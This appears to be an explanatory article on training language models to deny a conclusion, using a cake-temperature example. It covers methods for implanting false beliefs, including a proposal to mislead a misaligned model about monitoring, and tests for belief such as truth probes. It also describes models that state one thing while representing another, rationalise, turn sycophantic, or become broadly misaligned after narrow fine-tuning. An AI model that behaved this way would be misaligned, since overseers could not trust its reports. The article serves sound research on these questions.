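# Training a language model to reject a conclusion, and the effect on nearby reasoning

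## What it means to train a model to reject a conclusion

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large amount of text and then writes text in reply to questions and requests. It also picks up facts and opinions from what it learns. Its developer may later want it to deny one of these, for example because a fact is out of date or because the knowledge is dangerous. The developer can train the model further until it answers that the claim is false. This claim is called the *target conclusion*.

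Training a model to deny a conclusion does not determine how it will treat the reasons that support the conclusion, the consequences that follow from it, or other ways of stating it. The model may stop representing the conclusion as true, or it may deny the conclusion while still representing it as true. It may also produce made-up reasons for the denial or give contradictory answers to different questions.

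### What training changes in a model

A language model is a neural network made up of layers of simple computing units joined by connections. Numbers called *weights* set the strength of each connection, and training repeatedly adjusts them using examples. The weights store whatever the model has learned about cakes or gravity.

Training a model to reject a claim means changing its weights so that it denies the claim without being told to in its prompt. A *prompt* is the text the model receives as input, such as a user's question. Developers often put a standing instruction, the system prompt, ahead of the user's words. Prompts don't change the weights. If a developer writes "deny that cakes bake at 350°F" in the system prompt, the model denies it while the instruction is there, but the developer can expect the old answer again once the instruction is removed.

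*Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and fine-tuning adjusts the weights so that the tokens in the examples become more probable. For a question *x* and an example answer made of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the training minimises

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

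Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, train their models this way, counting the answer's tokens but not the question's. The formula has no term for belief, so a model can lower *L* equally well by coming to treat the target conclusion as false or by learning that questions about cakes call for a certain sentence.

In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces an output, a person or a program rewards or penalises it, and training makes rewarded outputs more likely. Many models also write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), these steps can improve accuracy and indicate how the model arrived at its answer. But they are not a full record of that process, and a chain of thought can read well without having produced the answer.

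### Four ways to train a rejection

The most direct method is to fine-tune the model on example answers that deny the claim or argue against it. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) had the model write these examples. They used a system prompt to request a false answer to each question, screened out unsuitable answers, and then deleted the system prompt, so the model trained on the questions and false answers without the instruction that had produced them. Examples can also include reasoning. For mathematics problems, the researchers requested worked solutions in which one step is wrong and every later step follows logically from that error.

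A developer can also use *synthetic document finetuning*, which trains the model on documents, rather than questions and answers, that describe a world in which the target conclusion is false. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, begin with a long description of such a world and extract its key facts. A language model then proposes kinds of document that might mention each fact, turns the proposals into specific ideas, writes several documents for each idea and revises them for realism. The researchers fine-tune on about 40,000 of these documents as if they were ordinary text from the original training. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found that the trained model tends to bring up the new fact in reply to unrelated questions. They reduced this by putting a short tag in front of each document and mixing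 in an equal number of ordinary web pages. How well the method works depends a good deal on how plausible the new claim is.

With reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the denial and leaves the wording to the model. Suppose a grading program gives one point to every answer that rejects 350°F and none to the rest. If the program checks only the final answer, a careful argument earns the same point as made-up reasons, and so does a chain of thought that supports 350°F until its last line and then rejects it. The reward therefore does nothing to encourage honest reasoning. Human graders can unintentionally have the same effect if they prefer answers that deny the claim.

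The remaining method edits the weights directly, without training examples. Slocum and colleagues use an algorithm called AlphaEdit, which needs the fact stated as a subject ("the optimal temperature for cake baking"), an old value (350°F) and a new value (450°F). The algorithm searches for a layer of the network that holds the fact and records the layer's activity for the subject and for both values. It then computes a change to one block of weights that makes the subject lead to the new value. To protect the rest of the model's knowledge, it allows only changes that leave the layer's response to about 20,000 samples of Wikipedia text nearly the same. An edit in this form cannot express a bare denial, because it needs a new value to replace the old one, and it supplies no argument for the new value.

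### Why developers want a rejection

The most ordinary reason to train a model to reject a conclusion is to keep the model up to date. For example, a model trained last year may name an official who has since left office, and the developer wants to remove that answer. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point out that an update that contradicts the model's earlier knowledge conflicts with it just as a falsehood would, even when the update is true. Experiments with false facts are therefore relevant to true corrections too, which is why so much of this research trains models on false claims about baking.

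Safety researchers have reasons to implant claims they know to be false. Wang and colleagues suggest teaching a model false information about hazardous subjects so that it misinforms anyone who tries to misuse it. They also propose making a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers do not share, easier to catch by giving it false beliefs about how closely people monitor it. Both uses fail if the model repeats the false claim when asked but acts on the true one.

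Opinions can be trained too. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes fine-tuning models on liberal and on conservative conversations and measuring how far the shift carried into other questions. The experiment is evidence that a model's opinions can be changed this way, but not much evidence about which companies do it. Checking the model's answers is harder for political opinions than for cake temperatures, because there is often no agreed fact to check them against.

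Censorship only partly overlaps with training a model to reject a conclusion. When a user asks about a banned event, a censored model that changes the subject has learned to withhold an answer, while one that says the event never took place has learned to reject a conclusion. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues draw much the same distinction, but they did not test censored models, so their results may not apply to such models.

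### The cake example

Wang and colleagues and Slocum and colleagues both trained models to give bad baking advice. A simplified version of their case is the running example here. A model has learned that 350°F is the right oven temperature for a cake, and its developer trains it to deny this and give 450°F instead. The original experiments implanted a set of errors, including one about frozen butter.

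| Role | Claim |
|---|---|
| Target conclusion | The right oven temperature for baking a cake is 350°F. |
| Paraphrase | A cake should bake at about 177°C. |
| Supporting claim | At 450°F the outside of a cake browns before the centre has set. |
| Supporting claim | Most published cake recipes use a temperature near 350°F. |
| Consequence | The cake programme of a smart oven should heat to 350°F. |
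| Consequence | A bakery that makes only cakes should budget for the wear on ovens that run near 350°F. |
| Control claim | Water boils at 212°F at sea level. |

The *nearby claims* are the paraphrase, the supporting claims and the consequences. Both consequences are based on test tasks from Slocum and colleagues, who asked their models to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The budget question doesn't mention baking temperature, so a model cannot answer it by reciting a trained sentence.

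A *control claim* is one that the model should judge the same way before and after training. This one, another kitchen temperature in Fahrenheit, was chosen to be close to the target so that it would reveal whether the model had simply learned to distrust such numbers. *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that implanting a fact in a model with 3 billion parameters (roughly, weights) changed related beliefs in the expected direction but also changed control beliefs. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the control beliefs changed less, and the related beliefs did not always change much.

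### What the trained model may do

Suppose the training has worked, and a user asks the model for the right temperature. It answers, "450°F. The old advice of 350°F is wrong." This answer is consistent with all four outcomes, so distinguishing them requires other evidence. This and all the other answers quoted from the cake model are invented for illustration.

Under *belief change*, the model treats the target conclusion as false in what it states, infers and does, and in its internal states. For example, a model that rejects the conclusion that 450°F is too hot for baking a cake sets a smart oven to that temperature. When a user complains that a cake came out burnt outside and raw in the middle, the model answers, "450°F is the normal setting, so check the size of your tin and the height of the rack." This is bad advice, but someone who sincerely held the false belief might give it.

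*Assertion without belief* means that the model states one thing while other measures show that it still represents the opposite as true. For example, a model might answer "450°F" whenever a user asks for its position on the right temperature for baking a cake, but write "cake: 350" when it fills in a smart oven's settings file, where nobody has asked for its position. Its internal activity might also mark 350°F as the true value. Researchers can look for this kind of mismatch in several ways, but what each method can establish about belief is a separate question.

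A model *rationalises* when the reasons it gives for an answer are not what led it to that answer. Suppose a user asks a model why 450°F is the right oven temperature, and it replies, "High heat seals the batter before the moisture can escape." The user objects that no such seal forms. The model answers, "In that case it is because home ovens run cool, so 450°F is about right after all." The model has replaced its reason but kept its answer, which suggests that the answer never depended on the first reason.

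Real transcripts are harder to interpret. Slocum and colleagues implanted the cake claim in Qwen3-32B, a model that writes a chain of thought. In one case, the model considered both temperatures, acknowledged that 350°F is common advice, and settled on 450°F. We can't tell from the transcript alone whether the model now believed the false claim and sincerely weighed the two temperatures, or only appeared to weigh them before giving a fixed answer. They also found that a model that reaches a view early in its chain of thought, true or false, seldom reverses it, which is consistent with either interpretation.

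*Plain inconsistency* occurs when the model rejects the conclusion in one form of the question but not in another. Asked in Fahrenheit, it answers "450°F", but asked in Celsius, it answers "about 175°C", which is the old temperature (about 350°F). This is possibly the easiest outcome to mistake for something deeper, but the model may have no hidden conviction and simply give inconsistent answers. Slocum and colleagues describe a real case in a model they had trained to accept an inverse cube law of gravity (the true law is an inverse square). The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text that stated it.

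These outcomes can occur together in one model. The cake model might still represent 350°F as true, tell the user a story about sealed batter, and revert to the old temperature in Celsius. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measured such a mixture in models fine-tuned on wrong answers. In open conversation, the models' answers were about as wrong as those in their training data, but when the models had to choose between options, they put more probability on the true one. A *truth probe*, a simple classifier that reads from a model's internal activity whether it represents a statement as true, was less able than before to distinguish the trained kind of error from the truth. The probe results therefore indicate a partial change in the models' beliefs that their choices did not show.

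*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives a reason to expect such mixtures. It argues that language models have no crisp beliefs that one could check, only "a collection of belief-like behavioral tendencies". If so, training may shift some of these tendencies and leave others unchanged. It would then often be better to ask how the model behaves on each kind of test than to ask which single outcome has occurred.

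### Emergent misalignment

Some experiments also test for damage far from the subject of the training. *Emergent misalignment* is an increase in harmful or deceptive behaviour after fine-tuning on narrow data. Domingues and colleagues count it only where both the prompt and the harmful content lie outside the subject of that data and a general loss of ability does not explain the behaviour. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) analyses the original case, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code went on to claim, among other things, that humans should be enslaved.

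By this standard, a model trained to recommend 450°F for cakes that also recommends it for muffins has only generalised its training. If it began to recommend violence to a user short of money, that would count as misalignment. The standard matters here because Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that models trained to state a false fact gave more misaligned answers the more strongly they still represented the true one.

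## When a model can be said to believe something

To say that a model still represents 350°F as true, researchers need to explain what it would mean for a model to believe something, and they need a way to measure it. Philosophers disagree about what it would mean, and different measurements sometimes conflict.

### Two accounts of belief

According to *interpretationism*, a system has whatever beliefs best predict its behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett applied this idea to raccoons, arguing that a scientist might prefer to call a raccoon's internal state a "registration" or a "data-structure" but would still use it to predict the animal's behaviour, just as one would use a belief. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) take the same attitude to language models in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*

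Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain such predictions by treating a system's desires as the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs as the views that would have to be true for those actions to succeed. If the cake model wants to help a user and sets the oven to 450°F, it presumably believes that 450°F is right. But the same setting fits a model that knows 350°F is right and wants to ruin the cake. One action can't show which explanation is right, so an interpretationist has to look at the model's behaviour in many situations.

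Under *representationalism*, a model believes a claim only if it has an internal state that represents the claim and affects its behaviour as a belief would. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) develop a version of this view for language models in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They look for an internal marker of truth or falsity that the model uses to generate text. They look inside the model largely for practical reasons, because a model offers less behaviour to study than a person does, but researchers can read and change every number in it.

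"Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs" gives four criteria for counting a model's internal representation of a claim's truth as a belief, each a matter of degree. The representation should be mostly right about things the model can be expected to know (*accuracy*). Representations of different claims should fit together logically and stay the same when the claims are reworded (*coherence*). The same method of reading the representation should work across subjects, such as cities, numbers and cakes (*uniformity*). The model should also use the representation to produce its output (*use*).

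Herrmann and Levinstein apply the accuracy requirement only to settled facts that the model ought to know, so it doesn't rule out a model sincerely but wrongly believing 450°F. Once a method reads the settled facts correctly, researchers can use it on claims where the model may be mistaken.

For experimenters, the two accounts disagree less than they seem to, because both require looking for effects on behaviour. Consider a model that gives 450°F in every answer, recipe and line of code while an internal mark still labels 350°F as true. An interpretationist would say the model believes 450°F. Herrmann and Levinstein would ask what the mark does. If changing the mark never changes the output, it fails the use criterion and is a poor candidate for a belief. If the mark does affect the output somewhere, an interpretationist could in principle find that effect too.

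### The objection that a model only plays characters

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that it is a mistake to speak literally of a chatbot's beliefs. A chatbot continues a conversation as some character would, and in their words it is "role-play all the way down", with no true voice behind the characters. On this view, a chatbot can neither state a falsehood in good faith nor deliberately deceive anyone. The cake model would be playing a character who thinks cakes bake at 450°F.

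Shanahan and colleagues think a chatbot keeps open a range of characters that narrows as the conversation goes on, rather than settling on one at the start. They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A user asks the chatbot to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions about it, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well, so it never settled on an object at the start.

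The 20-questions example is good evidence that the chatbot had not secretly chosen an object. It is weaker evidence about facts the model learned in training, since a chatbot that names Paris as the capital of France will normally do so again if the user regenerates the reply. Shanahan and colleagues also focus on models before fine-tuning, and they acknowledge that a chatbot could fix the 20-questions problem by writing its object in hidden notes, which models that write a chain of thought can now do.

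Goldstein and Levinstein consider a related worry, that small changes in a prompt can change a model's behaviour so much that no stable beliefs explain it. They think this may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs, and they offer two replies. Each conversation might be a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Or one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the variation, in which case the model sometimes says things it doesn't believe. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, also ties the agent to the conversation. He says the agent has "quasi-beliefs", meaning that we can interpret it as believing things, which leaves open whether it really does.

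Another reply is that a character's beliefs can be worth knowing about. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) describes two people acting out a scene, each keeping a picture of what the other's character thinks and revising it as the character acts. If that picture predicts the next line, an interpretationist has some reason to take it seriously. A sceptic can answer that the scene can be predicted just as well from the minds of the two players. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), which builds on the role-play account, allows that in a narrow context there is little difference between playing a believer and being one, though it treats a chatbot's professed desire for self-preservation as "mere" role play.

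Even someone who accepts the objection can ask how many of the characters the model plays were changed by the training. A model might recommend 450°F as a helpful assistant but write a novel in which a competent pastry chef sets the oven to 350°F. That change would be much shallower than one that also made the chef choose 450°F.

### Direct questions, paraphrases and entailed claims

Asking the model for the right temperature is the easiest test but also the weakest, because the developer trained the model on that question.

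Testing with paraphrases reveals when a model has learned only one wording, like the cake model that reverts to the old temperature in Celsius. But a model that has learned to recite the denial in every wording will pass the test, regardless of what else it represents as true.

It is harder for a model to get entailed claims right by reciting memorized text. Hase and colleagues made an early attempt to measure consistency across both paraphrases and entailed claims, using models with about 100 million parameters that they had fine-tuned to answer questions or judge statements true or false. On an easier set of questions, the model gave the same answer to both members of a paraphrase pair 69.5% of the time. On a harder set, in which it had to complete facts about people, it did so 25.8% of the time. Models were more consistent when they were right. On the easier set, consistency was about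 92% for correct answers and 61% for wrong ones.

The entailment test used pairs such as "A viper is a vertebrate" and "A viper has a brain". When a model correctly accepted the first kind of statement, it judged the second correctly 85.6% of the time. By the same logic, a model that denies that vipers have brains should also deny that they are vertebrates, but the models did this only 16.5% of the time. The high score therefore probably came more from the models judging each statement correctly on its own than from connecting the two.

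The researchers also changed one answer at a time and recorded which other answers changed with it. They saw no sensible pattern in the connections. In one dataset, changing any one of the most influential 5% of answers altered at least 390 of about 10,000 others. The models were very small by current standards, so the scores are weak evidence of what a model can do now, but later researchers still use the same kinds of test.

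A model can fail on an entailed claim for more than one reason. The cake model may keep recommending 350°F for a smart oven because it still represents the old temperature as true, or because it never related the two questions. A correct answer can also be misleading if the training examples happened to cover that consequence.

### Choices and bets

You can find out whether a person thinks rain is more likely than snow by offering them a choice between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that this works on language models, which can't receive the dollar and may not care about it. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) instead test whether one number, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, can account for its answers to many different requests about the same case.

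Their cases concerned patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players who might secretly be the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. There were 500 cases of each kind, and for each case the researchers made 16 requests. Three asked how likely something was. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to vote a player out, and many of these specified a bet or the cost of each kind of mistake. For a yes-or-no decision *j*, they assumed that

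$$\log\frac{P_j}{1-P_j} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0.$$

Here *z* is the degree of belief, between 0 and 1, and *P*ⱼ is the probability that the model answers yes. The number α*ⱼ* affects how much belief a yes requires, and β*ⱼ* controls how sharply the model switches from no to yes. Since β*ⱼ* is positive, a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely.

Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* from a model's stated probabilities and used it to predict its decisions, then did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions.

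Some requests put the same decision in different terms. One offered a bet that wins two points if an event happens and loses one if it doesn't, which is worth taking when the probability is above one third. Another told the model to act if the probability was above one third. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept the bet than to follow the instruction, while the strongest model showed little difference. So a weaker model that puts an event at 60% and then turns down a favourable bet on it may still have a single underlying belief that it converts into answers on different scales.

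This helps catch a cake model that says one temperature and sets the oven to another. It wouldn't catch a model that kept up the same pretence in all 16 answers, because one number would fit those answers too. Smolin and Wilder also studied ordinary models, not ones trained to deny a particular claim.

One experiment tested whether beliefs belong to the model or to the individual conversation. Two models each reasoned about a case several times, producing different passages of reasoning, and were asked for a probability several times after each passage. For a given case, about half the variation in the answers came from differences between the passages. Answers given after one passage usually helped predict decisions made after another, but they predicted decisions made after the same passage better. Conversations with one model therefore seem to share much of a belief, though the reasoning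 in each can change it considerably. A single transcript of the cake model is weak evidence about the model as a whole, which is a reason to repeat each question many times.

### Resistance to challenge and new evidence

Another approach is to challenge the implanted claim. Slocum and colleagues tell the model that it has just learned something false and should answer "according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". They also ask it to find the errors in a text that assumes the claim, and have a second model argue against the claim over four turns.

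A model that gives up the claim when challenged may have been repeating it without believing it. It may also be showing *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy, in which case it might drop a true belief just as quickly. Continuing to assert the claim doesn't show that the model believes it either, because training can make a model repeat a sentence under challenge without believing it.

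Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measure firmness more exactly. They distinguish the *content* of a belief, which is what it predicts now, from its *weight*, which is the number of new observations it is worth. Their experiments use a coin of unknown bias. An ideal observer who begins with every bias equally likely, and then sees *k* heads in *n* tosses, gives the next toss a probability of heads of

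$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

An observer who has seen one head in two tosses estimates the chance of heads at 0.5, and so does an observer who has seen 20 heads in 40. If the next toss comes up heads, the first observer's estimate rises to 0.6 and the second's only to about 0.51, because the second observer had much more evidence.

Li and colleagues found that a model can respond differently to the same evidence depending on how it is presented. They gave each model 64 coin tosses, either written out in order or summarised as a count of heads and tails. They chose pairs in which the model's estimates from the two formats matched to within 0.02, then added the same 16 new tosses to each. An ideal observer would revise both estimates equally. In four of the six models tested, the estimate based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the other. In a fifth, the estimate based on the written-out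 tosses moved 2.5 times as far, and the sixth treated the two formats alike.

To put a belief's weight in numbers, they fitted the equation

$$p_{\text{after}} = c + a\pi + S\kappa, \qquad w = m\,\frac{a}{S},$$

where π is the share of heads in the old evidence and κ the share in *m* new tosses. The slope *a* measures how much of the old belief remains, *S* measures the effect of the new tosses, and *w* is the weight. Sixty-four tosses should have a weight of 64. Across nine models of 8 to 397 billion parameters, they were worth 20 to 53 when written out and anywhere from 9 to 151 when summarised. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. When three of the models reasoned first and wrote down the counts, the weights came out at 58 to 67 in both forms.

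The researchers also inserted an answer directly by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity. In two models with 8 billion parameters, 16 new tosses removed at least three quarters of the insertion, while a neutral passage of the same length left it in place. A larger model with a different design kept the inserted answer about as well as it kept one based on real evidence.

All of these beliefs lasted only for a conversation, so the results don't show how a trained rejection behaves. Li and colleagues propose, but did not run, a more relevant experiment. It would fine-tune two models to give the same prediction, one on examples that resemble evidence and the other on the bare answer, then show both models evidence against it. For example, both models could predict that a cake should be baked at 450°F, but one might change its answer after a few reports of burnt cakes while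 the other never did.

### Answer probabilities

A model that always writes "450" may still give "350" a substantial probability. Researchers can detect changes that don't show in the written answer by comparing the two probabilities directly. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their test didn't do this. It counted a belief as changed whenever the top answer changed, so a fall in the probability of 350°F from 51% to 49% counted the same as a fall from 99% to 1%.

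But these are probabilities of words, which fine-tuning changes directly. They can also differ from the estimate the model gives when asked for one. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models Li and colleagues studied, adjusted its probability for the next coin toss to match the share of heads in 64 written-out tosses, but its stated estimate of how many heads to expect in 100 tosses hardly changed.

Asking a strong model how likely something is may be quite a good way to find out what it believes. In Smolin and Wilder's experiments, that one answer had, for the best models, over 90% of the predictive power of all their other answers combined. This supports relying on the answer when a model has no reason to misreport, but a model trained to deny a claim may have learned to misreport the claim's probability too.

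### How a truth probe works

A truth probe tries to read the model's view without relying on its answer. Slocum and colleagues built theirs as follows:

1. They took 200 general-knowledge questions with true or false answers attached, all on matters where the truth is not in dispute.
2. They fed each one to the edited model and recorded its *activations*, the list of numbers that one layer of the network computes, at the last token.
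3. They trained a simple classifier to separate the true items from the false ones using only those numbers.
4. They checked that the classifier also worked on other collections of true and false statements.
5. They turned each question about the implanted claim into two statements, one with the old answer and one with the new, and ran the classifier on both.

The classifier in step 3 is a logistic regression. It calculates

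$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}+b)}},$$

where **h** is the list of activations, and **w** and *b* are numbers adjusted until true statements score near 1 and false ones near 0. This training leaves the language model itself unchanged. For the cake model, Slocum and colleagues would count a success only if the probe classed 450°F as true and 350°F as false.

### Why a positive reading does not prove belief

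A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, which may not be truth. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that undisputed true statements also tend to be easy to verify online and widely accepted. In earlier work, they tested probes that scored over 80% on simple statements without negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell to between 40% and 60%, even after they included some negated sentences in the training. Probes trained to find logically consistent answers rather than correct ones failed similarly, because "most Westerners believe this" can be about as consistent as "this is true".

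Information can also be present in a model's activations without affecting what the model does. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss the example of Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. A probe identified whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. But the activations may have recorded only the moves, and the probe may have computed the board from them. To rule this out, researchers change the activations that the probe relies on. If the model's next moves then fit the altered board, the model was using that information.

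Researchers can test whether a model uses a supposed internal mark of truth by switching the mark from true to false and seeing whether the model gets worse at judging statements. If it does, that is evidence that the model uses the mark, but only for judging statements. Herrmann and Levinstein note that use is harder to test for beliefs in general, because honest and deceptive models both do better with true beliefs but act on them in quite different ways.

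When Slocum and colleagues argued for false claims only in a system prompt, standard probes classed most of the claims as true, but the models often abandoned them when challenged. The probes may have detected what was true according to the prompt rather than what the models believed.

A negative probe result doesn't necessarily show that a model disbelieves a claim. Slocum and colleagues tested a stricter probe on 20 false facts and 20 true ones that they had implanted in a model, along with 20 facts they had not implanted. For each fact, they trained the probe on the other 59 and tested it on the one left out. The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods. But it partly responded to how normal a statement seemed, and the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. A model could therefore represent an implanted claim differently and still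 believe it.

### Belief depth

Since every test has gaps, Slocum and colleagues combine several under the name *belief depth*, the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. It has three parts:

- *Generality* is whether the model uses the claim in tasks and reasoning that involve it only indirectly. They test this with practical tasks, questions about consequences, and rough numerical estimates.
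- *Robustness* is whether the claim survives longer reasoning, self-criticism and argument from others.
- *Internal representation* is whether the model's activations for the claim resemble those for true statements. They test this with probes.

Another language model judges whether each written answer fits the implanted claim or the original fact, and the researchers exclude answers that are too ambiguous to classify. Generality and robustness would both interest an interpretationist. Internal representation partly meets Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements, but showing that the model represents a claim like a true statement is weaker than showing that it uses the claim as one.

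### What each test can tell apart

| Test | What it helps to tell apart | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Whether the training produced the denial at all, but none of the four outcomes | Anything behind the answer |
| Paraphrases | Plain inconsistency from a denial that holds in every wording | A denial recited in every wording |
| Entailed claims | Belief change from a denial that stops at the target conclusion | Whether the model knows the connection, or learned the consequence separately |
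| Choices and bets | Belief change from assertion without belief, when the model acts on the old claim | A consistent pretence, or one belief expressed on different scales |
| Resistance to challenge | Belief change from a denial that collapses; possible rationalisation, when the reasons change and the answer stays | Stubbornness in a model that holds firm, and sycophancy in one that gives way |
| New evidence | Firmly held answers from loosely held ones | Whether a firm answer is a belief or a fixed rule |
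| Answer probabilities | Belief change from assertion without belief, when the old answer stays probable | Training that changed the words and little else |
| Truth probe | Belief change from assertion without belief, when the old claim still reads as true | Features that merely accompany truth, and information the model doesn't use |
| Truth probe with altered activations | A mark of truth that the model uses from one that only the probe can read | Uses outside the task tested |

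## What else must change when one conclusion is given up

Testing a model on entailed claims requires knowing which answers are correct. If the cake model stops accepting 350°F, should it also stop believing that recipe books recommend 350°F, or stop trusting recipe books? Philosophers and logicians studied this kind of question long before language models existed, and found that logic rules out some combinations of beliefs but usually leaves several acceptable ones.

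### The web of belief

The philosopher W. V. Quine, citing the physicist Pierre Duhem, argued in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) that experience never tests a claim in isolation. He pictured a person's beliefs as a connected fabric, which he later called a *web of belief*, that touches experience only at its edges. When an experience conflicts with the web, some belief has to change, and so do others connected to it. But the experience leaves "much latitude of choice" about which ones.

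Suppose a cake baked at 350°F comes out raw. The baker can give up her belief that 350°F is the right temperature, or she can keep it and decide that the thermostat is faulty or that she misread the clock. Quine held that people can keep any belief by changing enough of their others, even if they have to plead hallucination or alter a law of logic. He also held that any belief can be revised, and mentioned a proposal to simplify quantum mechanics by dropping the law of excluded middle, the rule that either a statement or its negation is true.

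In practice, people prefer small changes to their beliefs. Someone who walks down Elm Street and sees no brick houses will stop believing there are any there, rather than revise their beliefs about physics.

In Quine's picture, the pressure to revise beliefs comes from new experience at the edge of the web. A developer who trains a model to reject 350°F as the baking temperature instead targets a belief in the middle directly, leaving the recipes and successful cakes that supported it unchanged. Unless the developer also explains in the training examples why that evidence was misleading, the examples give the model no guidance about what else to change.

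### Removing, denying and replacing a claim

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the dominant formal theory of such changes in 1985. Their *AGM theory*, named after their initials, represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences, *K*, that includes everything those sentences logically imply. Nobody believes all the consequences of their beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi suggested reading *K* as what a person is committed to believing.

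The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) sets out the main operations on *K*. *Contraction* removes a claim without asserting its opposite. *Expansion* adds a claim and removes nothing. *Revision* adds a claim and removes whatever would contradict it. A later addition to the theory, *replacement*, swaps one claim for another. If C is "350°F is right" and D is "450°F is right", three of these operations would give the cake model different answers:

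| Operation | Notation | Answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Contraction by C | *K* ÷ C | "I don't know whether 350°F is right." |
| Revision by the negation of C | *K* * ¬C | "350°F is wrong." |
| Replacement of C by D | *K*[C/D] | "The right temperature is 450°F." |

A rule named after Levi connects the first two:

$$K * \neg C = (K \div C) + \neg C.$$

To deny a claim, a model must first drop the claim and then add the denial. A bare denial leaves 325°F, 375°F and 450°F all possible, whereas a replacement specifies one. Fine-tuning on denials targets the second row of the table. AlphaEdit targets the third, as do synthetic documents that describe a world where cakes bake at 450°F. A developer who only wanted the model to be less sure would want the first row, and training it to say "350°F is wrong" would go further than intended.

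AGM theory also assumes that a person always accepts the new claim. Logicians have since studied versions without this assumption. In Makinson's *screened revision*, for example, some core beliefs cannot be revised, and the person rejects any new claim that contradicts them. A developer wants the training to work as in the original theory, but a model could respond more as in screened revision and keep some beliefs even if it has learned to say otherwise.

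### Which premise has to go

Suppose the cake model holds these beliefs:

- A: Standard recipes say 350°F.
- B: Standard recipes give the right temperature.
- C: 350°F is right.

A and B together entail C, so deleting C alone doesn't work, because C still follows from the other two. AGM theory starts with the largest sets of beliefs that don't imply C. Here there are two, one containing only A and the other only B. A selection rule then picks the better set. If the rule ranks them equally, only the beliefs they share are kept. These two share none, so the model loses both A and B.

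The basic theory doesn't determine which set is better. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by *entrenchment*, roughly how useful they are in explaining things and making decisions, and giving up the least entrenched first. For example, people should normally give up a single fact before a law of nature. By that standard B is arguably better than A, since trust in recipes also supports conclusions about bread and roast chicken. But under B the model would have to deny that recipes give 350°F, which anyone with a cookbook can check.

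The model could also give up less by weakening B to "standard recipes give the right temperature for everything except cakes". This is consistent and keeps A and most of B, but doesn't explain why cakes should be different.

Two people with the same beliefs can respond differently to the same news. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe believes, as two separate facts, that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Bob believes that the party will support it and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party does. They agree about everything until they learn that the party opposes the subsidy. Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to. Similarly, two cake models could give identical answers before training and different answers after it if one had learned 350°F as a separate fact and the other had inferred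 it from recipes.

Reversing the training may not reverse its effects either. AGM theory includes a disputed principle called *recovery*, which requires that removing a belief and then putting it back restores everything lost with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. Someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, discovers that the book is a novel, and stops believing that she had any children. A reliable source then says that she did have a child. Recovery requires the reader to believe in both the son and the daughter again, which would be odd. Similarly, retraining a model to accept 350°F again may not restore its trust in recipes.

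### The cake example in probabilities

Beliefs come in degrees, and probability theory puts a number on how much has to give. For any two claims,

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ or } B) \geq P(A) + P(B) - 1,$$

because no probability exceeds 1. C is true whenever A and B both are, so

$$P(C) \geq P(A) + P(B) - 1.$$

Suppose A and B together imply C, and the model gives A a probability of 0.95 and B a probability of 0.90. For its probabilities to be consistent, P(C) must be at least 0.85. If training forces P(C) down to 0.05, the probabilities of A and B can add up to at most 1.05. They used to add up to 1.85, so their sum must fall by at least 0.80.

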